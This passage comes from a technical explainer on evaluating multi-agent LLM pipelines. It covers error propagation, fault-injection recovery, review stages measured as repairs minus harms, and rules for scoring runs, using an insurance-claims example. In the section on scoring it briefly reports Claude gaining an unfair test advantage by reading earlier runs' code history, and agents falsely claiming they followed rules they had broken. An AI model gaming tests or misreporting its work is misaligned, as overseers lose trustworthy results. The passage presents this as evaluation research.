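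The rewriter can influence the composer along three paths, whose sensitivities multiply to 0.32, 0.35 and 0.36. If each sensitivity measured a separate direct effect and all the effects pointed the same way, the three products would add up to about 1.03, almost three times the measured value. The measured value's agreement with a single path may therefore be partly luck.

In the published figures for the other pipelines, multiplying the sensitivities of individual steps matches the direct measurements less well. In System Q, multiplying the sensitivity from the planner to the company search by the sensitivity from the company search to the reranker gives 14.9, but the direct measurement is 9.0. In the public pipeline, multiplying along all four steps predicts that a change in the first query will shrink to a third of its size by the final answer, but the direct measurement was 1.19, a slight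 increase. Background variation distorts all of these numbers, so it's hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the multiplication.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) has a similar aim. Its model, REPA, combines each agent's measured response to errors into a prediction for the whole system. The paper's experiments support using REPA to compare how strongly errors spread, which is a more modest goal than predicting the exact size of an effect, and probably a more realistic one.

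### Small changes that switch the path

A ratio is a poor summary where the pipeline chooses between different paths. In 12.9% of System P's pairs, the two runs on the same request took different paths, for instance because only one of them searched again. Nilayam and Nayak define a *bifurcation threshold* as the smallest change in a stage's output that accompanies a change of path. In ordinary runs, the planner's threshold was about 0.10. For every other stage it was zero, so the path sometimes changed even when that stage's output was identical. This suggests that the planner was the immediate source of the path changes.

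When Nilayam and Nayak swapped the rewriter's prompt, the pipeline could take a different path once the rewritten request had changed by about 0.25. Most of their swaps caused changes of around 0.7, so the true threshold may be lower. Near the threshold, a moderate change in the request grew at the retrieval stage but altered the planner's output by only about 0.01. That small difference included the category that determines the next action, so the run took a different path.

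Nilayam and Nayak found that 37.5% of pairs took different paths after the prompt swaps, and they treat the rise from 12.9% as confirmation of a causal effect. The effect is plausible, but the rise is not a clean estimate of its size, because they ran the swaps on 115 requests that were already close to a switch, while the 12.9% comes from 500 requests of all kinds.

The measurements were still useful. System Q's reranker varied more between runs than any other stage, but the final reply depended little on it. The team tried removing the reranker, and the replies became better, more consistent and faster. In System P, a comparison of real outputs with the curated test data showed that a developer had raised the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected answers. In separate tests of each stage, the lower scores would have looked like faults in the stages themselves.

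### What a fault costs when later stages can see the problem

A stage can correct a wrong message only if it has another source for the right information. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much this matters by adding a deliberate fault and measuring the recovery. *Re-derivability* is their name for how far a stage can work out what it needs by going back to the original problem. Their earlier study of handovers measured what pipelines lose without a deliberate fault.

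The pipeline solves maths word problems in four stages, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. In every faulty run, Bu and colleagues inserted a false intermediate step and a line giving a wrong answer into the first stage's output. They used 120 problems and four open-weight models with roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters, and switched off the models' "thinking" mode.

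In the strict version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's message. In the other versions, one, two or all three of the later stages also received the original problem. The table compares the strict version with the one where all three received it. "Retained" is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it.

| Model | Previous message only: no fault | With fault | Retained | Problem also visible: no fault | With fault | Retained |
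|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 37% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 29% | 80.8% | 57.5% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 23% | 82.5% | 58.3% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 67% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 96% |

Each retained share is calculated against a matched no-fault baseline, which is the same pipeline with the problem shown to the same stages. The baseline must match because showing the problem to these stages also improves accuracy when there is no fault. For Qwen3-14B, it raised no-fault accuracy from 56.7% to 86.7%. If Bu and colleagues had divided the model's 60.0% accuracy with the fault by the strict pipeline's 56.7%, the retained share would have been 106%, wrongly implying that the fault improved accuracy.

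Even a matched ratio can be misleading by itself. Llama retained the largest share, but with no fault, its strict pipeline solved only 20% of the problems, compared with 51.7% for a single call to the same model. The fault caused no statistically detectable drop in accuracy because the pipeline had so little to lose.

The recovery is also not always specific to faults. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, seeing the problem raised accuracy by 26 and 40 percentage points more with the fault than without it. For the other two models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In a three-stage version of the pipeline, the difference was clearly above zero for all four models.

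Bu and colleagues also checked whether a longer prompt could explain the results. They gave the later stages the problem with some or all of its words replaced by blanks, which kept the number of words the same. The baseline was each model's accuracy in the no-fault pipeline with the full problem visible. Qwen3-14B retained 22% of that accuracy with every word blanked, 43% with half of the words visible and 69% with all of them visible. The other models also did better as more words were visible. Phi-4 did worse with the blanked prompt than with the full one, even though the blanked prompt was slightly longer.

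Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the first stage after the fault. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the retained share from 37% to 76% and added only about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 918 tokens per problem. Showing the problem to the next stage as well raised accuracy with the fault from 53.3% to 60.0%, but the retained share fell to 69% because accuracy without the fault rose even more.

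Giving the later stages all the earlier outputs didn't have the same effect. When those stages could already see the problem, adding the earlier outputs made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. Those outputs include the faulty message, so sharing them also passes on the fault. In earlier fault-injection work, Jia and colleagues attributed some systems' resilience to a shared pool of messages. Bu and colleagues say nobody had tested that explanation by varying what the agents could see.

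The loss of accuracy also depends on where the fault occurs and what the task is. Inserting the fault at the first, second, third or fourth stage of the strict pipeline with Qwen3-14B reduced accuracy to 20.8%, 20.0%, 32.5% and 1.7%, respectively. A fault in the last stage goes straight into the answer. With the same model, the pipeline retained 2.5% of its accuracy on problems about moving around a grid, but 99% on problems about coin flips. Coin-flip problems have only two possible answers, and the injected fault was weaker in messages without numbers.

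The percentages may not generalize. All the main results use one type of fault on the same 120 problems. Bu and colleagues disclose that they fixed their analysis plan only after seeing the accuracy curves. The prompts that showed a stage the problem still included a sentence saying that the stage didn't have the problem. The strict version is also an extreme case, since the widely used frameworks the researchers examined pass on more than the previous message by default.

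Frontier models with extended reasoning would probably make better use of the original problem, and they might detect contradictions that these small models missed. But even a better model can't recover a fact that is absent from everything it receives, and a plausible wrong number gives little sign of being wrong. The information each stage receives will therefore probably still matter, though how much it matters in a frontier pipeline is an open question.

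### The 17-fold figure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with several ways of organising a team. They report that teams amplified errors 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and a final step merged their results, and 4.4-fold when a central orchestrator assigned the work and checked it.

This can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and the independent agents on 37.0%, so they failed on 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for centralised teams was 1.01. Even if the independent agents had failed every task, their ratio would have been only 1.9.

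The first version of the paper defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The revised version treats that ratio as a separate, task-level measure and describes the 17.2 as a "trace-level" factor, estimated by analysing the tokens in the traces. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post about the study, instead describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which couldn't exceed 100%.

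A simple bound also rules out the most natural reading. If *n* agents each handle one subtask and fail with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this to show that a team of *n* agents without checks can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues used teams of up to four in their main experiments, so the increase could be at most fourfold. They also counted factual errors and found a much smaller increase. Independent agents made 4.6% more than the single agent, and teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer on average.

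The factor of 17.2 also explains little about success rates. In the paper's first version, which covered 180 configurations, a higher factor went with worse results on tasks that involve many tools. In the revised version, which covered 260, that relationship was no longer statistically significant and its sign had reversed. A higher factor still went with lower success where the single agent was already good, but this result was not significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. The analysis also uses one value of the factor for each way of organising the agents, across all benchmarks, so it can't easily separate error amplification from the other differences between the teams.

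The abstract of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), instead emphasises the finding that extra agents help less once a single agent does well. It mentions the link between errors and the single agent's success, but not the 17.2 figure. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) criticises the underlying model for describing patterns without a structural explanation and for not separating the size of a task from the way the agents are organised. There seems to be no independent replication of the 17.2 figure so far. Nilayam and Nayak nevertheless cite it as context for their own ratios, which measure something else.

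There is better evidence that the effect of using a team of agents depends on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, independent agents lowered average success from 56.8% to 17.0%.

### Reporting what each stage can see

In experiments by Bu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's pipeline kept either 37% or 69% of its accuracy on the same problems with the same fault, depending on what the later stages received. An evaluator should therefore specify which inputs each stage receives before injecting faults, and report them with the result. "Full context" is too vague, because it could mean all the earlier outputs, the original request or both. The no-fault baseline should use the same kinds of input, and the report should give the accuracy with and without the fault as well as the ratio between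 them.

The design diagram may not fully show those inputs, since a framework can add earlier messages or cut long ones without the developer noticing. The evaluator has to check the messages recorded in the traces.

In the claims pipeline, the decision stage receives the extracted facts and one clause. If it also received the policy schedule, with the renewal date and the current excess, it could notice that the 2025 clause doesn't apply. Suppose the insurer tests that version, finds that it usually catches the wrong excess, and later removes the schedule to save money. The test result would no longer hold, even if the decision stage scored as well as before on correct inputs.

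## What review stages add to a run

Giving the decision stage more information can catch a wrong excess. Many developers instead add a separate stage that checks earlier work. In the claims pipeline, a reviewer could read the documents, the clause and the proposed payment before the letter goes out, and send the decision back if something looks wrong.

Suppose the insurer tests this reviewer and finds that it flags 80% of wrong payments. That score doesn't show how many policyholders will benefit, because the benefit depends on four things:

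- whether the reviewer notices a fault
- whether the payment changes as a result
- whether the new payment is right
- whether right payments stay as they were

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) likewise treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities.

### Repairs minus harms

A review stage changes accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one (a repair) or a right answer into a wrong one (a harm). Its net effect is the number of repairs minus the number of harms.

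Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how this depends on accuracy before the review. If *A* is that accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it harms, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Suppose the claims reviewer repairs 30% of wrong payments and harms 5% of right ones. If 600 of 1,000 payments were right before review, it repairs 120 and harms 30, so accuracy rises by 9 points. If 900 were right, it repairs 30 and harms 45, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Repairs and harms balance when accuracy before review is *A* = r / (r + h), where r is the repair rate and h is the harm rate. Here *A* is about 86%, so improving the earlier stages can turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one.

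Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers without any new information. Always accepting the second answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and question set. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths word problems | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 230 of 1,319 (17%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) |
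| Repairs | 381 (35% of wrong answers) | 122 (35% of wrong answers) |
| Harms | 44 (19% of right answers) | 159 (5% of right answers) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model repaired the same share of its wrong answers and harmed a much smaller share of its right ones, but still lost accuracy because it had so many right answers to lose. (The smaller model normally solves far more than 17% of such problems, so something about the set-up may have held back its first answers.)

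*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that does better, correcting 10.8% of wrong answers and making 3.9% of right ones wrong. At those rates, it would improve any system that starts below about 73% accuracy.

The formula weights repairs and harms equally. An insurer may not want this, since a repair that corrects a payment by €20 doesn't make up for a harm that denies someone €1,600. Zhang therefore also gives a version that multiplies the harms by a chosen weight and subtracts the cost of the extra computation.

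### Changes that end wrong

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied two forms of review. In self-correction, a model answers a question and then reviews its own answer. In debate, three copies of a model answer separately, then see one another's answers and revise their own over four more rounds. The study covered five models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, and four sets of maths and science questions. The main analysis covers 14 combinations of model, question set and form of review.

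When an answer changed, the new one was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the group. How often answers changed varied much more, from 1.3% to 21% in the debates. Nilayam and colleagues call any change of answer a "detection", although they acknowledge that random variation or formatting differences can also cause one. They conclude that more agents, rounds or self-correction passes can't be expected to improve accuracy when most changes lead to wrong answers, unless changes are very rare.

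Debate can raise accuracy even when most changed answers end up wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate of change in the debates on problems from AIME, a US maths competition for school students. There, 84% of its changes ended in a wrong answer, but its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

The harms can be estimated from the published figures. Over a whole debate, the rise in right answers equals repairs minus harms, so subtracting that rise from the number of changes that ended in a right answer gives roughly the number of harms.

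| Debate group | Changes | Ended right | Net change in right answers | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 431 | 68 | +46 of 540 | 22 (5% of changes) |
| GPT-4.1-nano, hard MATH-500 problems | 1,251 | 246 | −28 of 2,358 | 274 (22%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K word problems | 426 | 27 | −81 of 900 | 108 (25%) |

GPT-4.1 gained on AIME because it started with few right answers and changed few of them to wrong ones. About 340 of its 431 changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

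The estimates for the other two groups conflict with a statement in the paper. Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of changes affected an answer that was already right, so they count harms together with failed repairs. For Llama, that would mean at most 8 harms. With 27 repairs, its accuracy should have risen by about 2 points, but it fell by 9.

Unreadable answers can't explain the difference. When the grading program can't read an answer in one of two consecutive rounds, the study excludes that step from its count of changes, but this affected only about 17 of Llama's 3,600 steps. Even if all of them had lost a right answer, repairs would still have outnumbered losses by 27 to 25. Harms must therefore have been far more common than the paper states, at least for Llama and GPT-4.1-nano.

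Unreadable answers do matter for Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model gained about 97 right answers, but only 54 of the counted changes ended right, so at least 43 of the extra right answers must have come from steps that the study left out. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may just come from a second chance to give a readable answer.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

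Recording the reviewer's verdict separately from the revision avoids much of this guesswork. In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions. After a rejection, Gemini received the criticism and revised its solution once. The table compares Gemini as its own reviewer with gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from another developer.

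| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Answers changed after rejection | 35 of 59 | 24 of 28 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 |
| Harms | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

Self-review detected more faults but led to fewer repairs. It also rejected 18 right answers, a third of the total, and did little damage only because Gemini kept its answer in 15 of those cases. The same reviewer would have done much more harm if Gemini had changed its answers more readily in response to criticism. Tanveer notes that all three right answers that changed became wrong, but this is inevitable when a problem has only one right answer.

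The 6-point difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could easily be due to chance. The difference in false rejections is much clearer, although a provider's limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews and Tanveer counted those as acceptances.

A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected two solutions and changed no final answers, but doubled token use. By contrast, *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) found that even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters gave better results than no critic, and that the critic's size made little difference. In that design, the next stage revises the answer whatever the critic writes, so a weak critic can't block a revision by accepting everything.

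How criticism reaches the next stage can matter more than its quality. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition maths problems. One was a pipeline with a planner, an executor that wrote the answer, and a reviewer. In the other, three agents discussed the problem and all had to approve an answer before submitting it.

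The pipeline's reviewer was right 86% of the time when it flagged an error, compared with 64% in the discussion. But correct criticism changed the next answer only 34% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 94% in the discussion, and the discussion solved more problems overall, 89.2% against 85.2%. The pipeline's resistance to criticism helped when the criticism was mistaken. It kept the right answer in 92% of those cases, compared with 71% in the discussion.

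When Yang and colleagues then required the executor to acknowledge each criticism, the share of correct criticism that changed the answer fell from 34% to 18%, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. When they instead put the criticism directly into the executor's working context, final accuracy rose to 86.3%. The two designs differ in many other ways, including cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignored criticism. It does show that a reviewer's precision is a poor predictor of how often its advice will change the result.

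### Noticing a fault that nobody can repair

In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested a pipeline in which one stage makes a decision, a second audits it and a third handles difficult cases. All three stages used GLM-5.2. The 60 cases came from a public database of complaints about financial companies. Each case had four versions: clean evidence, a summary that lost details, missing evidence and conflicting evidence.

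Degraded evidence tended to increase the share of outputs with a valid format. At the decision stage, that share was 51% with clean evidence, 85% with the summary, 58% with missing evidence and 79% with conflicting evidence. The other stages showed the same pattern, though the increases for missing evidence were within the margin of error. But the decision stage's success rate fell from 51% to zero with all three kinds of degraded evidence.

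The audit detected the degraded evidence in all 141 of its readable outputs for those cases, but the third stage recovered none of the 112 cases for which its output was readable. Rahman concludes that detection and recovery are separate functions. That is sensible, but the experiment provides weak evidence about how well either works.

The labels for success, detection and recovery came from the model's own output, and no independent person checked them. A stage counted as successful only if its output had a valid format and included a positive judgement of validity. Every readable output succeeded with clean evidence, but none of the 385 readable outputs with degraded evidence did. If the model was right that the degraded evidence could no longer support a decision, this measure may have counted appropriate caution as failure.

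The pipeline also failed to complete all three stages successfully in 43 of the 60 cases with clean evidence (72%). In 40 of those, at least one output had an invalid format, and the other three were incomplete. This low baseline left a lot of room for formatting to improve. Rahman ran the experiment only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

Rahman didn't test extra searches, a different model or a human reviewer. The zero recoveries are less surprising because the third stage had no new source of evidence.

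The insurer's reviewer could likewise detect that the clause and the date of the loss belong to different policy years but lack access to the current clause. Referring the claim to a human would then be the right response, even though it doesn't correct the payment. An evaluator should count referrals separately, because treating them as failures would favour a reviewer that guesses.

### Repairs, harms and blame

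*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) counted repairs and harms at two successive stages. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the proposal, and a critic gave the final answer. The study used 673 questions and eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, all of which newer models have long since overtaken.

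Claude had the highest repair rate as an executor, 10.0%, with a harm rate of only 0.25%. As a critic, it had a repair rate of 3.0% and a harm rate of 1.9%. Barrak doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, and that could determine whether the critic raised or lowered accuracy. If both are shares of all questions, the critic added about 1.1 points of accuracy. If the repair rate is a share of wrong answers and the harm rate a share of right ones, the same critic would lower accuracy by about 1.2 points when 85% of the answers it receives are right.

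Barrak also says that the "vast majority" of failures that later stages didn't repair began with the planner, but gives no overall figure. The planners' own error rates varied widely; on one set of exam questions, Gemini's was 7% and GPT-4o's was 40%.

The rule for assigning blame is likely to give the planner a high share. A wrong final answer counts as the critic's failure if the executor was right, as the executor's if only the planner was right, and as the planner's in all other cases. A question that all three models would have got wrong by themselves therefore counts as the planner's failure, even though a better answer from the planner might not have helped. An evaluator could test whether it would have by replacing the planner's answer with the correct one and rerunning the later stages.

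### Review by stronger models

Newer models can make very effective reviewers, but they can still do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. One model wrote a program, then either it or the other model reviewed the program and returned a final version. The reviewer could not run the program.

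| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Failing programs repaired | Passing programs harmed | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

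Review by GPT-5.5 improved its own programs overall but made Claude's worse. More of Claude's programs already worked, so there were fewer to repair and more to break. GPT-5.5 also repaired a smaller share of Claude's failing programs, and broke a larger share of the working ones, than it did with its own. Some repairs were trivial. In one case, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading a correct program.

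The reviewer always had to write out a final program, so it never separately decided whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking for that decision first. Letting the reviewer run tests would probably help too, since a failed test is new evidence. The study covers only one pair of models and one kind of task, so the results may not extend to other uses, such as insurance claims.

Even the best review in the table didn't beat Claude working alone, which passed 91.4% of the problems at about half the cost. This seems to be common. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) formed 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models and had each model in a pair review the other. When the stronger model reviewed the weaker one, the result was better than the weaker model's own answers in 42 of 48 cases, but better than the stronger model's own answers in only one. Counting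 both directions, review beat the stronger model alone in 9 of 96 cases.

The main reason was that reviewers tended to follow the answer they were reading. Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the reviewer could answer correctly by itself but the other model got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, the stronger model gave the right one only 40% of the time, and the weaker model 17%.

When a slightly weaker model reviewed a stronger model's answers, leaving the right ones alone mattered most. Zhang and Shrestha compared reviews that improved the stronger model's results with reviews that made them worse. Both groups adopted about a quarter of the right answers that only the reviewer had found. But on questions that only the stronger model could answer, the successful reviews kept 92% of its right answers, compared with 72% for the harmful ones.

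The same two models did better when they answered independently and a small statistical program chose between their answers. This was on average 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than review, depending on which model reviewed, and it was also cheaper. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly worked without extended reasoning, so the size of the advantage may differ for frontier models. An insurer with two models could similarly have each decide the claim independently and send disagreements to a human. That would still miss an underpayment if both models received the 2025 clause.

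## Turning one execution into a score

Suppose the claims pipeline has finished processing the kitchen-floor claim. To score the run, an evaluator has to decide where it began and ended, record what happened, check the result and whether the run followed the rules that applied along the way, and combine these checks. Each choice can change the score of the same run.

### From the request to the final state

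The run begins when the claim arrives, and the pipeline should start from a known state. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every run because Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the code history from earlier runs. In the claims pipeline, an old payment order could make a failed run look successful.

The end of an execution is harder to define, because the letter may go out before the bank accepts the payment order. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar problem in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents with a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. Some of these runs passed by accident. The insurer could count an execution as finished when the bank has accepted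 the order and the letter has gone out, when a human has taken over, or when ten minutes have passed.

The trace must include the information the evaluator wants to check. If nobody recorded the searches, an empty list of searches doesn't mean the pipeline made none. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditKIT, an evaluation library that addresses this by labeling each kind of information in an imported trace as observed, inferred or unavailable. If information that a metric needs is missing, AuditKIT leaves the metric unscored instead of giving it a zero.

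The pipeline's own account of its work is poor evidence of the final state. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents follow a long rulebook, and nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the rules, often citing the sections it had broken. The evaluator should check the payment system instead.

Even a check of the final state can be too easy to pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. This can happen when the right outcome is an unchanged database. When the insurer should reject a claim, the evaluator would also need to check that the policyholder received a correct explanation.

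### Rules that apply throughout the run

Some rules concern the whole run, so checks of single steps can't enforce them. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes runs in which every step passes its check and the run still breaks the policy. Suppose the insurer requires a human to approve payments above €1,500, and the pipeline settles the kitchen-floor claim with two orders, for €1,000 and €600. Each order is below the limit but the total is above it, so a check has to add up all the payments for the claim. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compares an evaluator that sees only the last action with one that also sees the earlier steps, which would expose this kind of gap.

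The trace may also lack a fact that determines whether the pipeline broke a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents could not see such facts, and human reviewers found violations in 286 of 300 runs on risky tasks. Adding general rules to the prompt, but not the facts, reduced this to 122. If the insurer has frozen payments to a policyholder and no stage looks this up, the trace won't show a problem, so the evaluator has to check the insurer's records as well.

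### Runs that end without an answer

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 claims. The pipeline decides 700 correctly and 100 incorrectly, crashes or runs out of time on 90, refuses 30 and hands 80 to a human. It was correct on 70% of all claims, but on 87.5% of the 800 it decided. AuditKIT reports success over all cases and over decided cases, so readers can see the difference.

Dropping the unfinished runs raises the score and changes the mix of claims. Long or contradictory documents are more likely to cause a timeout, so the remaining claims are easier than the ones the insurer receives.

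*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. (The "pipeline" in the title is the scoring procedure, not the system under test.) On one task, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and because the program ignored the rest, it reported a score of 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions gave 0.2%. A standardised procedure, with different prompts and better answer extraction, gave 70.9%. The 0.2% would still be the relevant figure for a product whose next stage could not read those answers either.

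Scoring a technical error as an answer can be just as misleading. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program found a few "correct" letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 brought the score to 81.4%.

The insurer should decide before the test how to count each kind of ending:

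- **Crashes and timeouts** are failures if they could also happen in real use. If the test equipment caused the problem, the evaluator can repeat the run and report having done so.
- **Refusals** pass if the pipeline should have refused that request, and fail otherwise.
- **Retries** inside the pipeline count as part of the run. If the evaluator restarts failed runs and keeps only the successful attempt, the score describes a pipeline that has an automatic restart.
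- **Handovers** to a human need their own category, with a count of how many were justified. Otherwise, a pipeline that hands over every difficult claim could look either excellent or useless.

### Combining the checks

The table shows scores for three runs of the kitchen-floor claim. The first two are the earlier runs with the old policy and the misread date. In the third, the pipeline pays the right amount without the approval that the insurer requires above €1,500. The scores for the four stages, from extraction to letter, are invented. The required checks cover the facts, the policy, the payment, the letter and the approval. The only serious violation on the insurer's list is a missing approval.

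| Rule | Old policy, underpaid | Misread date, paid correctly | No approval, paid correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage scores | 1, 0.2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Final result only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| All required checks pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Any serious violation fails the run | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Worst stage | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
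| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Scoring only the *final result* works well when the result is easy to verify and how the pipeline reached it doesn't matter. But it misses rule violations and can't distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one.

Requiring *all checks to pass* makes sense if every check is necessary. But it ignores severity, so a harmless misread date counts as much as a €300 underpayment. The checks' own errors also add up. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of good runs, and these errors are independent, about 11% of good runs will fail (1 − 0.98⁶).

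Failing the run for *any serious violation* works for a short list of violations that good work elsewhere can't make up for. Used alone, this rule doesn't count ordinary mistakes, so the underpaid claim in the table passes.

Scoring a run by its *worst stage* is useful if one weak stage is usually enough to spoil the result. This method ignores absorption, and it gives the same score to a run with one weak stage and a run with four.

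A *weighted mean* gives partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The mean works for qualities that can compensate for one another, such as the clarity and tone of a letter. But it hides a decisive failure among successes, as with the underpaid claim that scored 0.80, and a developer can raise the score by adding easy checks.

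The *geometric mean* of *n* scores is

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

It penalises low scores more than the ordinary mean does, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. This can be a reasonable compromise if a serious weakness should count heavily without always failing the run. But the evaluator has to be sure that a low score reflects poor work and not missing data.

*QuantumNovelty* (Kashani, 2026) describes a system that reviews quantum computing papers and scores each of its own runs from 0 to 100 on six dimensions. The runs on all five outside papers got the same six scores: 8, 20, 27, 30, 30 and 40. Their geometric mean was 23, and their ordinary mean would be 26. The 8 was for "novelty rigor". Kashani had not run the stages that create the novelty files, and the scoring program gave a low score because it couldn't find them, not because the papers lacked novelty.

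Kashani acknowledges that the 23 measured how complete the runs were, not the papers' relative quality. The five results were identical because each run had the same six numbers, and any rule would have combined them into the same score. The geometric mean made this hard to see, because 23 out of 100 looks like a bad grade. Labeling novelty "unscored" would have been much clearer.

An evaluator can also combine rules. The insurer could sensibly fail any run with a wrong payment or a missing approval, and use a weighted mean to score the quality of the remaining letters.

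Cost and delay need different rules. A run's cost is the sum of the costs of all its calls, including failed attempts. If a run costs €0.10 on average and 80% of runs succeed, each success costs €0.125 on average. The total doesn't show which stage is expensive.

An execution's delay is the total time along the longest path through the pipeline. Suppose extraction takes 2 seconds. A 4-second policy search and a 6-second fraud check then run in parallel, followed by a decision that takes 3 seconds and a letter that takes 2. The stages take 17 seconds in total, but the policyholder waits 2 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 13 seconds. A faster search wouldn't shorten the wait. If the fraud check took only 1 second, the wait would fall to 11 seconds, and the search would be on the longest path. Looking only at the longest path can therefore miss stages that would become the bottleneck if another stage got faster.

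### Flawed outputs and flawed runs

A system can have more flawed outputs than another and still have fewer flawed runs. Suppose two systems each complete 100 runs with four outputs per run:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 20 of 400 | 32 of 400 |
| Runs containing a flaw | 20 | 8 |
| Sound outputs | 95% | 92% |
| Clean runs | 80% | 92% |

System A is better by outputs and system B is better by runs. A's flaws all fall in different runs, whereas every flawed run of B has four flawed outputs. In general,

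share of flawed runs = average flaws per run ÷ average flaws per flawed run

which is 0.20 ÷ 1 = 20% for A and 0.32 ÷ 4 = 8% for B.

If any flaw spoils the result for the user, system B is better. But if an employee corrects every flaw before the result goes out, system A is better, because it needs 20 corrections and B needs 32.

A low flaw rate per output can still affect many runs when the runs are long. With a 1% flaw rate, 20 outputs per run and independent flaws, the share of runs with at least one flaw is

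1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If the flaws cluster so that each flawed run contains four on average, only 0.20 ÷ 4 = 5% of runs are flawed. Readers can't tell which of the two cases holds from a report that gives only the 1%.

### Scoring the result or the route

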